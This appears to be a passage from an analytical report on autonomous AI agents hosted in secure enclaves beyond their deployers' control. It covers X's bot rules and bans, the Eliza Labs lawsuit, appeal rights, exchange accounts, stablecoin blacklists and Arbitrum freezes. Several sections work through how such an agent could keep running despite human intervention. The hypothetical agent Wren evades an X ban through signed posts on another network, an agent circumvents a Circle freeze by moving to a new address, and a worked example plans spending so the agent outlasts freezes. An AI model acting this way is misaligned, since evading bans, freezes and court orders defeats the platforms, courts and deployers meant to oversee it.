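Google's vouching option is a rough precedent, although it is meant for human users. One account holder vouches for another, and if the second then violates Google's policies, Google may restrict both accounts. A rule like that gives people a reason to be careful about which agents they vouch for. It would also give deployers of enclave agents a reason to want a way to stop them, since the platform could restrict the deployers' own accounts for conduct they had made themselves unable to control. Deployers who had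 no way to stop their agents might decline to vouch for them.

### Whether the rules push honest agents into hiding

The platforms have serious reasons for these demands. According to Cubbins, programs had been filling conversations on X with repetitive AI replies and cryptocurrency spam within seconds of popular posts. Google cites fraud and spam. When X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in July 2026, Bier described the platform's core value as "providing an authentic pulse on humanity", according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). Anyone harmed by a bot also needs a person to complain to or sue.

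One objection to the rules is that they penalise disclosure. An agent that declares itself automated must accept a label, a named manager and limits on replies, while one that hides avoids all of these until someone catches it. Suppose that declaring reduces an account's value by a fraction λ, that X catches a hidden bot with probability *p*, and that a caught bot loses all its value. A deployer who cares only about the account's value then does better by hiding if *p* < λ. If the label and the limits would halve an account's value, X has to catch more than half of the hidden bots to make declaring the better choice.

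X can raise *p*, as liveness checks do, or reduce λ. Its restriction on replies in February 2026 probably increased λ for conversational bots. X could reduce λ by promising not to subject declared bots to liveness checks, since their label already shows that they are automated. Its automation rules contain no such promise, and a bot that posts on a schedule will always produce "automated-looking activity".

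The objection is persuasive for a shopping assistant or a chatty companion, but less so for an agent like tee_hee_he. Hiding that a machine ran the account would have destroyed its appeal. Anyone, including X's staff, could also have read its code to check its proof. For such an agent λ is close to zero, and the "Automated" label might even attract followers.

The rules give this kind of agent an incentive to misrepresent its relationship with its deployer. X wants a human manager, and the easiest way to satisfy it is to name one and let readers assume that this person is in control. A deployer who takes the duty seriously may also keep a login to answer X's questions, honour opt-outs and pass a liveness check. X would probably accept this arrangement, but the agent's claim that no person could post in its name would no longer be true.

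## Suspension and bans

When X decides that an agent has broken its rules, X can respond with measures ranging from hiding a few posts to banning the agent's deployer from the network. How much the agent loses depends on which measure X chooses and which secrets the enclave holds.

### From reduced reach to a ban

The table lists seven measures in rough order of severity. The entries are for an agent like tee_hee_he, whose program holds the account's password but posts with an access token. Most of the measures are sanctions listed in X's authenticity policy.

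| Measure | What happens | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced reach | X leaves posts out of search results, recommendations or timelines | Post as before, to fewer readers |
| Lock | X blocks the account until the user passes a check | Nothing on X until the program or a person passes |
| Loss of a feature | X turns off direct messages, for example, for a limited time | Everything else |
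| Revoked access token | X, the user or the app's owner cancels one permit | Log in with the password and request a new token |
| Suspended developer app | X stops accepting every token issued to that app | Log in with the password, but post by program only through another approved app |
| Suspension | X blocks the account until it decides otherwise | Appeal, and use its mailbox, its wallet and other networks |
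| Ban | X permanently excludes the account holder, including from new accounts | The same, but with no permitted way back unless an appeal succeeds |

X uses "suspension" for the last two. It permanently suspends accounts the first time it detects a severe violation, and a separate rule against "ban evasion" extends the exclusion to other accounts.

This order suits human users better than enclave agents. An agent with nobody to take a liveness check can stay locked out indefinitely, so a lock is worse for it than a revoked token.

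Reduced reach is the hardest measure for a program to detect. X can restrict a post so that it appears only on the author's profile. The server still accepts the post, and anyone who visits the profile can see it. The program could monitor its view counts, but a fall from 2,000 views per post to 40 might also happen because its posts had become less interesting.

Some sanctions also require a decision by the user. X may require the user to delete certain posts or edit a confusing profile, and someone who has broken the rule on multiple accounts may have to choose one to keep. A human can read the notice and respond, but an enclave agent needs a routine for each of these decisions, written before the handover.

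### The Bobu experiment

The magic show that Sun and colleagues ran with an enclave illustrates how little it takes to stop an agent that has only access tokens. Audience volunteers let an app post through their X accounts. The trick needed only one post, but each volunteer clicked a button that gave the app permission to read, post, and follow or unfollow people. The owner of an ordinary app could have kept the tokens after the show and used them to advertise a worthless cryptocurrency.

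The enclave prevented this because its program received the tokens directly and the makers never saw them. A smart contract on Arbitrum, a blockchain that runs on top of Ethereum, counted each use so the program could not post twice with the same permission. The contract also kept a public log of events during the show, including the posts.

But the enclave could not guarantee that the posts would appear. X issues tokens to an app that belongs to a developer account, and the owner of that account could have revoked the app's access in the middle of the show. Sun and colleagues call this a "liveness attack", an attack that stops a program from working. They describe it as one of the prototype's most unsatisfying limitations.

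A volunteer could also withdraw consent on X's settings page. With 30 volunteers, one withdrawal would have left 29 posts, but the app's owner or X could have stopped all 30 at once. Recruiting more volunteers would not have made the show safer from either.

Sun and colleagues suggest putting the developer account under an enclave's control too. This could stop its owner from interfering, but X could still suspend the app.

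They considered tokens sufficient for a magic show, where little was at stake, and noted that the users still owned their accounts. The tee_hee_he agent also took the password, so if someone had revoked its token, its program could have logged in through another scripted browser session and authorised a new one. X's current rules punish such sessions with permanent suspension, so automatically replacing a revoked token could cause a much worse problem than the revocation.

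### Eliza Labs v. X

In June 2025 X suspended the accounts of Shaw Walters and the company he founded, Eliza Labs, which makes free software for building AI agents. Neither account belonged to an enclave-hosted agent, but the lawsuit that followed is the best-documented dispute over agents' access to X.

According to Eliza, X approached the company in 2024 to discuss agents on its network. Eliza and Walters said they shared detailed development plans, according to RTÉ's *Musk's X hit with antitrust lawsuit by software startup Eliza Labs*. They alleged that X pressed them to buy an enterprise licence for $50,000 a month in the weeks before the suspensions. They said they declined, and that X suspended both accounts without warning or a legitimate reason (The Block's *Eliza Labs founder sues Elon Musk’s X over alleged anticompetitive actions* (2025)).

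The Defiant's *Eliza Labs Files Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's X* adds that X sent Eliza a cease-and-desist letter, and Eliza said it complied. Walters said X then demanded technical details in return for reinstatement and eventually stopped answering. In July, during these talks, X's sister company xAI released a companion chatbot called Ani. Eliza alleged that X had used the talks to extract Eliza's knowledge for competing products.

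Eliza and Walters sued X in San Francisco on 27 August 2025. *Eliza Labs Sues X Corp, Alleging Fraud and Antitrust Violations* (Agraz, 2025) lists fraud and unlawful removal from the platform among the accusations. The plaintiffs wanted X to restore the account immediately and pay more than $75,000, according to CryptoSlate's *Eliza Labs files antitrust lawsuit against X, alleging AI agent monopolization*. One common type of federal case requires more than $75,000 to be in dispute, so the figure is not an estimate of what Eliza lost.

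The complaint mainly alleged that the licence demand was a "pretextual barrier" to keep small and open-source developers off X (MLex's *Software developer hits X Corp. with US antitrust claims over de-platforming* (2025)). That may be true, but X may also simply have decided to charge its heavier commercial users for access to its programming interface, which Eliza had benefited from using for free. The timing of Ani's release in July is weak evidence of copying, since xAI had probably been working on the chatbot before the suspensions in June.

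In October, X asked the judge to move the case to Texas because its terms of service require lawsuits to be filed there (MLex's *X seeks transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025)). The judge agreed, finding that Eliza had not shown the "grave inconvenience" needed to override the clause (MLex's *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025)). X had adopted the clause in November 2024, after moving its headquarters to Bastrop, near Austin. Transnational Litigation Blog's *X Has a New Forum Selection Clause* (2024) remarks that the courts named in the clause are far from Bastrop.

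Other users who sue X should expect the same result. A judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California also sent *Anthony Trupia v. X Corp., et al* (2026) to Texas, following a third case with the same outcome. Trupia had not opposed the move.

Eliza amended its complaint in November to add xAI and continued to contest the transfer (MLex's *Eliza Labs filed second amended US antitrust complaint against X Corp., xAI* (2025)). On 23 December MLex reported that both sides had agreed to dismiss all claims (MLex's *Eliza Labs, X agree to dismiss US antitrust suit over AI agents* (2025)). The Texas court then dismissed the antitrust claims "with prejudice", so Eliza can't bring them again (MLex's *Eliza Labs antitrust claims against X Corp. dismissed by US court* (2025)).

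No court decided whether X had a good reason for the suspensions, whether the licence was a pretext, or whether anyone copied anything. The October ruling concerned only where the case belonged. Eliza may have reached a settlement, or concluded that the case was too weak or too expensive. Walters was posting on X again by August 2026, when he announced there that Eliza's cryptocurrency token was "dead" (The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026)). This would fit a settlement that restored his access, but X could have let him back for another reason.

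### Removing accounts by the thousand

When X removed the 42,000 chatbot accounts in July 2026, Bier objected to "using AI to programmatically engage with users without a human in the loop", as The News International reports. He objected to the lack of human involvement rather than to AI-written text. X presumably still allows people to send replies drafted by a chatbot if they press "send" on each one themselves, even if readers receive the same words.

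An enclave agent that talks to people falls on the wrong side of this line because its makers designed it to prove that no human is in the loop. An agent that only publishes posts, as tee_hee_he did, has a better case, since it may not "engage with users" in Bier's sense. Bier was also commenting on a spam campaign, not setting a formal rule. X's written rules still allow some bots to post without a person approving each message, but X's spam filters, or the staff who tune them, may not exempt an agent that follows those rules.

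It is unknown how many of the 42,000 removals were mistakes. X did post live updates on the campaign for 24 hours, according to *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (Montti, 2026).

More is known about individual errors at Meta. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes one case, drawing on reporting by the New York Times. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, citing its rules on fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal, adding, "You cannot request another review of this decision."

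In the same month, Meta said it would give AI a larger role in deciding which accounts break its rules and in handling appeals. It later laid off thousands of staff, some of whom had done this work. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals.

Meta replied that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also pointed out that older tools had banned all five accounts the Times had asked about. This fairly answers the charge that the new AI is worse than people, though the figures are Meta's own. If staff would have banned 1,000 accounts by mistake, a 13% improvement would still leave 870, and Meta didn't say in its reply how those users would get their accounts back. The number of signatures isn't a reliable measure of how common mistakes are, because people can sign without having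 lost an account.

A ban like Athenia Rodney's, also described in Constantin's article, would be especially hard for an enclave agent to reverse. Hackers took over the accounts of Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, and Meta then deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal agency and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn. None of this worked until the Times intervened. An agent has no identity documents. If its deployer sent their own, Meta might restore the account to the deployer, who could then post as the agent.

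Publicity may also have helped Bankr, an AI agent that trades cryptocurrency for people who send it text commands. X and the messaging service Telegram both suspended it on 9 October 2025, hours after it launched on Telegram. Its supporters posted the slogan #FreeBankr and tagged X's managers, and X restored the account within hours without giving a reason (The Block's *Bankr bot resumes activity on X after suspension sparks crypto community backlash* (2025)). X's staff might have corrected an error even without the campaign. Telegram had not restored Bankr by the next day. A little-known agent couldn't count on press coverage or a campaign by supporters.

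### Appeals in Europe and the United States

A user who thinks X has made a mistake can appeal. An agent could too, if its makers had prepared it to, but it would need to know what X thought it had done. X took down the Seers agent's account, and the agent's builder could only guess which rule X had applied.

In the European Union, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform to give users its reasons when it restricts a post or an account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms. The platform must set out the facts, the rule it applied, any use of automated tools and the ways to challenge the decision. This duty covers demoted posts, so users should also learn when a platform reduces a post's reach. It does not cover "deceptive high-volume commercial content", and a platform that mistook an agent for a spam bot might rely on that exception.

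Article 20 then gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform may not decide the complaint by software alone, and qualified staff must supervise the process. Hanson runs her business from Portugal, where the Act applies, so a purely automated rejection would seem to conflict with this rule.

Human review need not be prohibitively expensive. If X had received a complaint about each of the 42,000 accounts it removed, and each complaint had taken ten minutes to review, the work would have taken 7,000 hours, or about four people's work for a year. Reviewing complaints about all of X's enforcement would take far longer, and spammers could add to the work by filing complaints automatically.

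Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. This costs the user little or nothing, and the body should normally decide within 90 days. Its decision does not bind the platform, which must cooperate in good faith but can refuse to restore the account. The user can still go to court. A platform that breaches the Act can be fined up to 6% of its global annual revenue, according to Fortune (2026), but the user doesn't receive the money.

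These rights have limits. Articles 17 and 20 concern decisions based on illegal content or the platform's terms, so X might argue that they don't apply when it closes an account that is no longer commercially viable to serve. They also protect only users who are in the EU or established there. A deployer in Chicago who rents an enclave in Frankfurt probably doesn't qualify, because the user is the deployer rather than the program.

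American law mostly protects the platform. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops people from suing an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and courts have often treated decisions to remove users or their posts as publishing decisions. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a federal court in California held in *Ryan v. X Corp.* that Section 230 protected X against claims over a suspended account, even though X had allegedly used AI to choose which account to suspend. A deployer therefore can't avoid Section 230 merely by showing that no person at X made the decision.

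Eliza also argued that its removal was a move to destroy a competitor rather than a publishing decision, RTÉ reports. The argument is plausible where a platform sells a rival product, but the dismissal left it untested. Most deployers couldn't use it because they don't compete with X.

There are good reasons to protect platforms. If every spammer could demand a trial, X would have to leave far more spam in place. But the same protection leaves users whom X suspends by mistake with no practical way to make it reconsider.

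Users who lose access to a platform may not be able to take the dispute to arbitration. Law360's *X Corp. Says Crypto Gambling Company Bribed X Employees* describes a dispute in which the company behind two gambling websites claimed that X had unfairly removed its access. X told a federal court in Texas that the company could not arbitrate these claims.

### Who can appeal for the agent

The Digital Services Act gives its rights to a "recipient of the service", which it defines as a natural or legal person who uses the service. An AI agent is neither, so any complaint it writes has to be made on behalf of a person or organization that uses the service.

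The deployer is the obvious substitute, because they probably hold the contract with X. X might object that the deployer has publicly renounced the account and no longer uses it. The deployer has a strong reply, because X's terms make them responsible for whatever the agent posts. X can hardly seek damages from them as the user and then deny that they are the user when they complain.

Finding out about the decision in time may be harder for the deployer, unless the program forwards messages from X. The six-month period for filing a complaint begins when X informs the user of the decision, and the deployer could argue that X did not inform them by sending a message they had no way to read.

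A successful appeal can still undermine the agent's claim to exclusive access. If X lifts the suspension, the agent can resume posting with its existing password. If X instead sends the deployer a reset link, as it might after a theft report, the deployer gains control of the account. The deployer should therefore ask X to restore the account with its password and email address unchanged.

In an American court, the deployer would also have to show that the suspension harmed them. Eliza could point to customers and lost growth. A deployer who has announced that the account belongs to a machine will find it harder to claim its lost income as their own.

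A company set up by the deployer to hold the account would solve part of this problem. It could receive notices and bring a complaint or lawsuit without its directors having a login. But it would need at least one person willing to act for it, perhaps years after the original makers had moved on. That person could decide not to appeal, which would give them some influence over whether the agent returned.

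### An agent that signs its posts

Suppose an enclave agent called Wren has 50,000 followers on X. Its program generates an Ethereum key inside the enclave, and the free field of its attestation quote contains its X username and the key's public address. Wren signs everything it posts, but X then bans the account.

An Ethereum-style signature is 65 bytes, or 88 characters in a compact text encoding, which would leave 192 of the 280 characters in a standard X post for the text. Wren could instead publish its signatures in a log on a blockchain, much as the Bobu program logged its posts. The log would remain after X took the posts down, and its dates would show that the key had belonged to the X account before the ban.

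Wren now opens an account on Farcaster, a social network on which an Ethereum key controls each account. It posts a signed message *m* giving its old and new usernames. A follower can check the signature *σ* without help from X, using the public key *pk* from the old attestation or log. If Ver(*pk*, *m*, *σ*) = 1, the holder of Wren's key signed the message.

An impostor could copy Wren's old posts, with their genuine signatures, to another account. To expose such copies, Wren should include in each signed message the account it is posting from and a number that goes up by one each time. The impostor can't use Wren's key to sign a message that names the impostor's account. Followers would also want a new attestation, because the signature identifies the key but not the program now using it.

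This way, Wren keeps its identity after the ban but probably loses most of its followers, because it can no longer post on X to say where it has gone. If one follower in five hears about the move and a quarter of those join Wren on Farcaster, it keeps 2,500 of its 50,000 followers. It would keep more if its X profile had always named its other accounts. When X suspended Bankr, its founder directed users to Farcaster and other services, and Wren's deployer could do the same.

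X's rule against ban evasion forbids a banned user like Wren from creating a new account, repurposing an existing one, imitating the suspended account to replace it, or having someone else operate an account on its behalf. The deployer could probably announce Wren's new address, but posting Wren's messages every day would look like operating an account for it. X could also suspend a spare account opened a year before the ban, because it reserves the right to suspend any account that it believes "the same account holder or entity" is operating in violation of the ban, whenever the account was opened.

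Wren's signatures make its position on X worse because X's staff can check them as easily as a follower can. Signing posts from a new account would prove to X that Wren is evading the ban, but without signatures its followers couldn't distinguish it from an imitator.

A ban may also affect the deployer's other accounts. X lets one user operate up to ten accounts for different purposes. Suppose a deployer has ten agents on X, each with an independent 5% chance of being banned in a given year. The chance that at least one is banned that year is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. X might then treat the ban as applying to the deployer, as the account holder, and suspend the rest.

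An agent is better protected if it has accounts with several companies, as Qu and colleagues expect agents to have. If each of three networks had an independent 20% chance of banning Wren in a given year, the chance of losing all three accounts would be 0.2^3, or 0.8%. But bans may not be independent. Bankr lost its X and Telegram accounts on the same day, possibly because both companies saw the same behaviour or received the same complaint. A network like Farcaster reduces this risk because no single company can take an account away from the holder of its key, although companies whose apps display Farcaster posts can still leave out Wren's.

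## Exchange balances and tokens that can be frozen

An agent banned from X can open an account on another network, but it can't replace money that a company refuses to release. The risk of a freeze depends on whether the agent holds a balance at an exchange, a token that a company issued, or ether under its own key.

### What an exchange owes its customer

Suppose an agent sends 1 ether to an account at Coinbase, a large American exchange. The ether moves to an address whose key Coinbase holds, which often also contains other customers' ether, and Coinbase adds 1 ether to the account's balance in its own database. This custodial balance is a claim on Coinbase for 1 ether. The enclave protects the agent's login, but to spend the balance the agent must ask Coinbase to make a transfer, which Coinbase signs only if it accepts the request.

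The exchange in effect owes the customer a debt, though exchanges promise a stronger claim to coins in their contracts. Under Coinbase's (2026) terms for accounts opened through another company's app, the customer keeps title to the coins, and Coinbase's creditors have no claim on them. Kraken, another large exchange, makes a similar promise in its *Terms of Service* but warns that a court may disagree. Dollars at Kraken are closer to a plain debt, because in most countries Kraken may invest the money and keep the interest.

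Legal title to the coins matters most if the exchange goes bankrupt, when an owner should get the coins back and an ordinary creditor might get a fraction of their value. Title does little to help an agent pay a bill today, since the agent can't move the coins without the exchange, whoever owns them.

### Opening an account

Exchanges check identities because anti-money-laundering laws require it. Most countries base these laws on standards from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body. Under FATF's Recommendation 10, financial institutions should verify who each customer is, identify the "beneficial owner" (the human who ultimately owns or controls the customer), and keep checking that transactions fit what they know about the customer. An institution that can't complete these checks should refuse or close the account. Recommendation 15 applies the same duties to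 cryptocurrency exchanges.

Coinbase's terms for individuals require the user to be an adult who lives in the United States. Coinbase may ask for the user's name, address, date of birth, taxpayer number and government identity document. Kraken accepts adults and validly formed organisations, and requires a current email address, mobile number and street address. The evidence it collects includes passports, driving licences and selfie videos. An agent can supply the email address, but it needs a person for most of the rest, including any liveness check.

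The account can therefore be in the deployer's name or a company's, but not the agent's. A Coinbase customer promises to use the account "only for yourself" unless Coinbase has agreed otherwise in writing, and a Kraken customer promises not to use it for anyone else's benefit. A deployer who holds the account in their own name and announces that the balance belongs to the agent comes close to admitting a breach. They could reply that a program isn't a person, so nobody else benefits, but then the money is the deployer's and their creditors can claim it.

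If the deployer died, the exchange would treat the agent's savings as the deployer's money. Coinbase may freeze an account if it has reason to believe that the customer has died. It then waits for a representative of the estate to open a new account and moves the whole balance there. The savings would go to the deployer's heirs, even if the agent still had a working login.

Exchanges accept software that acts for a customer. In June 2026 Coinbase introduced a service that lets a customer's AI agent trade and pay from the customer's account. The agent can have a separate portfolio, and Coinbase compares this to giving someone a gift card instead of access to your bank account. The customer decides what the agent can access, and Coinbase monitors its payments like any others. This suits someone who wants an assistant, but an enclave agent's makers want to show that no account holder can overrule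 it.

### A company as the customer

A deployer could instead form a company to hold the account. Under Coinbase's business terms, the company must be a corporation, a limited liability company with more than one member, or another type that Coinbase chooses to accept. It also needs an authorised representative, an adult "with authority to transact and exercise control over your account". Coinbase may ask for the representative's and the owners' home addresses, social security numbers and identity documents.

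The company provides a name for the account, but it needs a human representative, who has the power that the enclave was meant to remove. Suppose Ana and Ben own the company, Ana is its representative, and the enclave holds the login. Ana can tell Coinbase that the company wants a new login or wants to close the account, and Coinbase has good reason to act on her request. If she refuses to make one, the owners can appoint someone else. They can also dissolve the company and divide its money.

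Ana and Ben could sign an agreement never to do any of this, but outsiders would again be relying on a promise not to interfere. If Ana broke the agreement, Ben could sue her. Coinbase isn't a party to it, though, and might already have paid out.

Spreading the ownership thinly wouldn't remove the need to identify a human either. If nobody has a controlling stake, under FATF's standards the exchange must look for whoever controls the company by other means. If it finds nobody, it must identify the senior manager, and a company managed only by a program wouldn't have one to name.

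A company has one clear advantage over an individual: it can outlive its officers. If Ana dies, Ben can appoint another representative, and the balance stays with the company.

### Questions, holds and closures

The checks continue after the account opens. Coinbase screens customers against sanctions lists, monitors their transactions, and can ask for more information when it thinks this necessary. Kraken can demand proof that a customer still meets its conditions. Only the deployer or the company's representative can provide a passport when asked, so that person has the same kind of veto over the agent as a liveness check gives them.

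The exchange can hold the money while it waits for an answer. Kraken's terms let it suspend withdrawals for "an indeterminate amount of time" to make sure the customer is complying with its terms or the law. Coinbase can cancel or reverse a transaction it suspects of involving fraud or money laundering, even after debiting the account. Coinbase can't recall coins once it has broadcast a transfer to the blockchain, including a withdrawal to the agent's own address.

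The exchange might not explain why it has put a hold on an account. American law forbids a financial institution from telling customers that it has reported them for suspicious activity, and Coinbase's terms say it need not disclose the details of a decision to restrict an account. This secrecy helps investigators, but an agent can't correct a mistake because nobody will tell it what the mistake is.

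Coinbase may close an account immediately "for any reason at its sole discretion". ConductAtlas records similar wording in Coinbase's main user agreement, so customers who deal with Coinbase directly have no better protection. After a closure, the customer normally has 90 days to move the coins out, which is fairly generous for an enclave agent if its program can recognise the closure and has an address ready to receive the coins. An account opened through another company's app also closes if that company and Coinbase stop working together, even if the agent has done nothing wrong.

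The 90 days don't apply if the law, a subpoena or a court order prohibits the transfer. The order may have nothing to do with the agent. If a former business partner sues the deployer, a judge could order Coinbase to freeze every account in the deployer's name, including the one the agent uses. If the US Treasury puts the deployer on its sanctions list, Coinbase must block the account until the Treasury removes the deployer or grants a licence.

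An exchange sometimes suspends withdrawals for all its users. Since January 2026, a company in the Binance group has been the custodian of users' coins on Binance. On 29 October, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance. It promised to cover its users' losses, but a week later it was still reopening withdrawals in stages. An agent with all its money there and a hosting bill due that week could have lost its server.

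### How an issuer blocks an address

An agent can avoid the exchange by keeping tokens under its own key. Stablecoins are an obvious choice because their issuers promise to redeem each one for a dollar, and hosting bills are usually in dollars. The best known are Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC.

Ethereum's nodes keep track of ether themselves, but they leave stablecoin balances to a smart contract that the issuer wrote. Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, explains that both contracts include a blacklist that the issuer controls. Let *B*(*a*) be 1 if address *a* is on the list and 0 if it isn't. Circle would freeze 3,000 USDC at an agent's address as follows:

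1. Circle sends the contract a transaction that calls its "blacklist" function with the agent's address. Only the holder of a particular Circle key can do this.
2. The nodes run the function, which sets *B*(*a*) to 1. The balance is still 3,000 USDC.
3. The agent signs a transfer of 100 USDC to its hosting company. The signature is valid, and a validator puts the transaction in a block.
4. Before changing any balance, the contract looks up *B*(*a*), finds a 1, and cancels the transfer. The agent still pays the transaction fee in ether.
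5. If Circle changes its mind, it calls a second function that sets *B*(*a*) back to 0.

USDT works in much the same way, with two differences. First, a blocked address can't send or receive USDC, but it can still receive USDT, which it then can't spend. Second, Tether can erase a blocked address's balance and issue the same number of new tokens to someone else, such as the victim of a theft. Version 2.2 of USDC's contract has no function for erasing balances, but Circle can replace the contract's code.

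The enclave can prove that nobody else can sign for the agent's address, but it can't stop the issuer from freezing tokens there, because the issuer doesn't need the agent's signature. Freezing is also cheap. Whale Alert (2026), which tracks large transactions, recorded Tether's freeze of about 175 million USDT at a single address on 29 October. The fee was 0.033666 ether, or roughly $75.

### Recent freezes

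That freeze was part of the response to the Binance theft. Tether blocked about $1.57 billion in USDT, and Circle blocked $823 million in USDC (Chowdhary, *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack*, 2026). Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis firm, said this happened within roughly the first hour (EconoTimes, *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds*, 2026). Together, Binance's partners froze about $3 billion, a little under half of what the thieves took (EconoTimes, *Binance Says Partners Froze About $3 Billion in Stolen Assets After Hack*, 2026).

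Ordinary freezes are much smaller. On 9 November, in a single Ethereum block, Tether blocked five addresses holding a total of 24.35 million USDT (EconoTimes, *Tether Blocks Five Ethereum Addresses Holding 24.35 Million USDT*, 2026). The largest held 13.25 million. An agent with a few thousand dollars is an unlikely target by comparison.

The agent could still be blocked by accident. Daodu warns that issuers can block innocent people whose addresses received stolen tokens through a private trade. The risk is greater for an agent that publishes its address, as tee_hee_he did in its first post, because it can't stop a thief from sending it USDC. A well-designed agent would receive payments at one address and keep its savings at another that it never publishes. It would also check where a payment came from before moving it to the savings address, since the ledger would show the transfer.

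A stablecoin freeze affects only that issuer's token. If Circle blocks the agent's address, the agent can still spend USDT or ether from it.

### What the GENIUS Act requires

Congress passed the GENIUS Act, the first American federal law on stablecoins, in July 2025. It takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. Issuers must hold at least a dollar of reserves for every dollar of tokens, and they count as financial institutions under the main American anti-money-laundering law. They must also have the technical means to block, freeze and reject transactions that violate federal or state law.

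The Act lets a company issue stablecoins only if it can and does comply with "lawful orders" to seize, freeze or burn tokens, or to prevent their transfer. Such an order must come from a court or an authorised federal agency under federal law, identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable particularity, and be open to review or appeal. American exchanges may offer a foreign issuer's tokens only if the issuer is also able and willing to comply.

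A deployer therefore can't expect a mainstream American issuer to offer a dollar token that nobody can freeze. The right of appeal gives some protection against mistakes, but a person or company would have to bring the appeal for the agent. The Act sets a minimum and doesn't require issuers to wait for an order before freezing tokens. Freezes within an hour of a theft work because they are faster than courts usually act, but that speed also means an innocent holder may have to argue their case after losing the use of their money.

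An issuer's duty to identify customers covers only people who hold accounts with it. An agent can receive and spend USDC under its own key without proving its identity, and would have to do so only if it asked Circle, the issuer, to redeem the tokens for dollars.

### Arbitrum's Security Council

Ether has no issuer, but its safety depends on the blockchain it is on. Algithami notes that networks built on top of Ethereum are often the practical choice for agents making frequent, cheap transactions. One of these networks, Arbitrum, has a Security Council that can make emergency changes to it.

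In April 2026 attackers stole $292 million from Kelp DAO, a cryptocurrency project. The Council responded by moving 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, from an address linked to the theft into a frozen wallet (The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026)). It did this without the attackers' private keys, as the law firm Travers Smith points out in *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*.

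The Council used this power again after the Binance theft, on about 8,426 ether and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own ARB tokens. 蕃新聞's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) reports that on 30 October the Council temporarily changed the code of the Inbox, a contract on Ethereum that passes messages to Arbitrum. The Council then moved the assets from addresses linked to the theft to a frozen address and restored the original code. Those transfers didn't need the usual valid signature, Ver(*pk*, *m*, *σ*) = 1. An enclave couldn't have prevented this, because the network itself changed what it would accept.

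Only a vote of ARB holders can release the assets. Binance asked for them on 5 November and expected the process to take about 49 days, including a forum discussion, an informal vote, a formal vote and a waiting period. By December a vote had drawn 160.6 million ARB in favour, above the required quorum of 150 million (CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026)). Meanwhile the price of ether had fallen from about $2,217 to $1,579, so the frozen ether had lost over $5 million in value.

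An agent that the Council froze by mistake would find this process almost impossible to complete. Binance offered to cover, without limit, any legal claims against Arbitrum's foundation, its developers and the Council's members. A formal proposal also needs the backing of at least a million ARB. A contributor to the forum thread *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) supported the April freeze but complained that Arbitrum had published no criteria for using the power. The criticism is fair, but both known cases involved millions of dollars in stolen ether, and the Council would be very unlikely to rewrite a contract over an agent's $2,000.

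Ethereum itself has no such council. Moving someone's ether there without their key would take another network-wide change like the one in 2016.

### A worked example with $10,000

Suppose an agent has $5,000 in a Coinbase account in its deployer's name. It also has $3,000 in USDC and $2,000 in ether on Ethereum, controlled by a key that only the enclave holds. Hosting costs $400 a month.

| Who | What they can stop | On what ground |
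|---|---|---|
| Coinbase | $5,000 | Any reason, though it normally allows 90 days for withdrawals |
| Circle | $3,000 | A lawful order, sanctions, or its own decision |
| A court or authorised federal agency | $8,000, through orders to Coinbase and Circle | A lawsuit, an investigation or sanctions |
| The deployer | $5,000, by asking Coinbase for access or closing the account | They are Coinbase's customer |
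| Ethereum's validators | The $5,000 in USDC and ether, if a majority keeps refusing the agent's transactions | No established ground |
| Whoever runs the machine | The agent's use of all $10,000, by switching it off | An unpaid bill, a breach of the hosting terms, or no reason at all |

If Coinbase, Circle and a court all act, the agent has $2,000 in ether left, which pays for five months of hosting. If ether then fell by 29%, as it did between 30 October and early December, the agent would have about $1,420, enough for three and a half months. The agent needs *nc*/(1 − *d*) dollars in ether to cover *n* months of hosting at *c* dollars a month after ether falls by a fraction *d*. It would need about $3,400 to cover six months after a 29% fall.

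If the agent had kept its ether on Arbitrum to save on fees, the Security Council could in principle have taken the last $2,000. If it had kept its USDC at Coinbase, either company could have frozen it. The agent should pay its bills from the Coinbase balance first, because that is the easiest to freeze, and spend the ether last.

The agent would face another problem if its hosting company accepted only USDC, because Circle's contract would reject any USDC sent to or from the blocked address. The agent could generate a new address, send its ether there, and swap some for USDC through a smart contract that trades tokens. This would work until someone traced the transfers on the public ledger and Circle blocked the new address too. It would be a reasonable way to keep the server running if Circle had blocked the first address by mistake, but if Circle was obeying a court order against the deployer,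 the deployer might have to explain to a judge why an agent they built was circumventing the order.

### Could the agent keep only ether?

An agent could avoid exchanges and issuers by holding only ether on Ethereum. The tee_hee_he agent did roughly this, since Nous Research let it send and receive "purely ethereum". No company could have closed its wallet or blacklisted its ether.

The main drawback of holding ether is its changing price. An agent that put $10,000 into ether at the end of October had about $7,100 by early December, a loss equal to seven months of hosting fees. The price could equally have risen, but a fall hurts an agent with regular bills more than a rise helps it. For a small, honest agent, such a fall is probably a greater danger than a stablecoin freeze. Keeping enough ether for a few months of hosting and the rest in stablecoins looks safer than keeping only ether.

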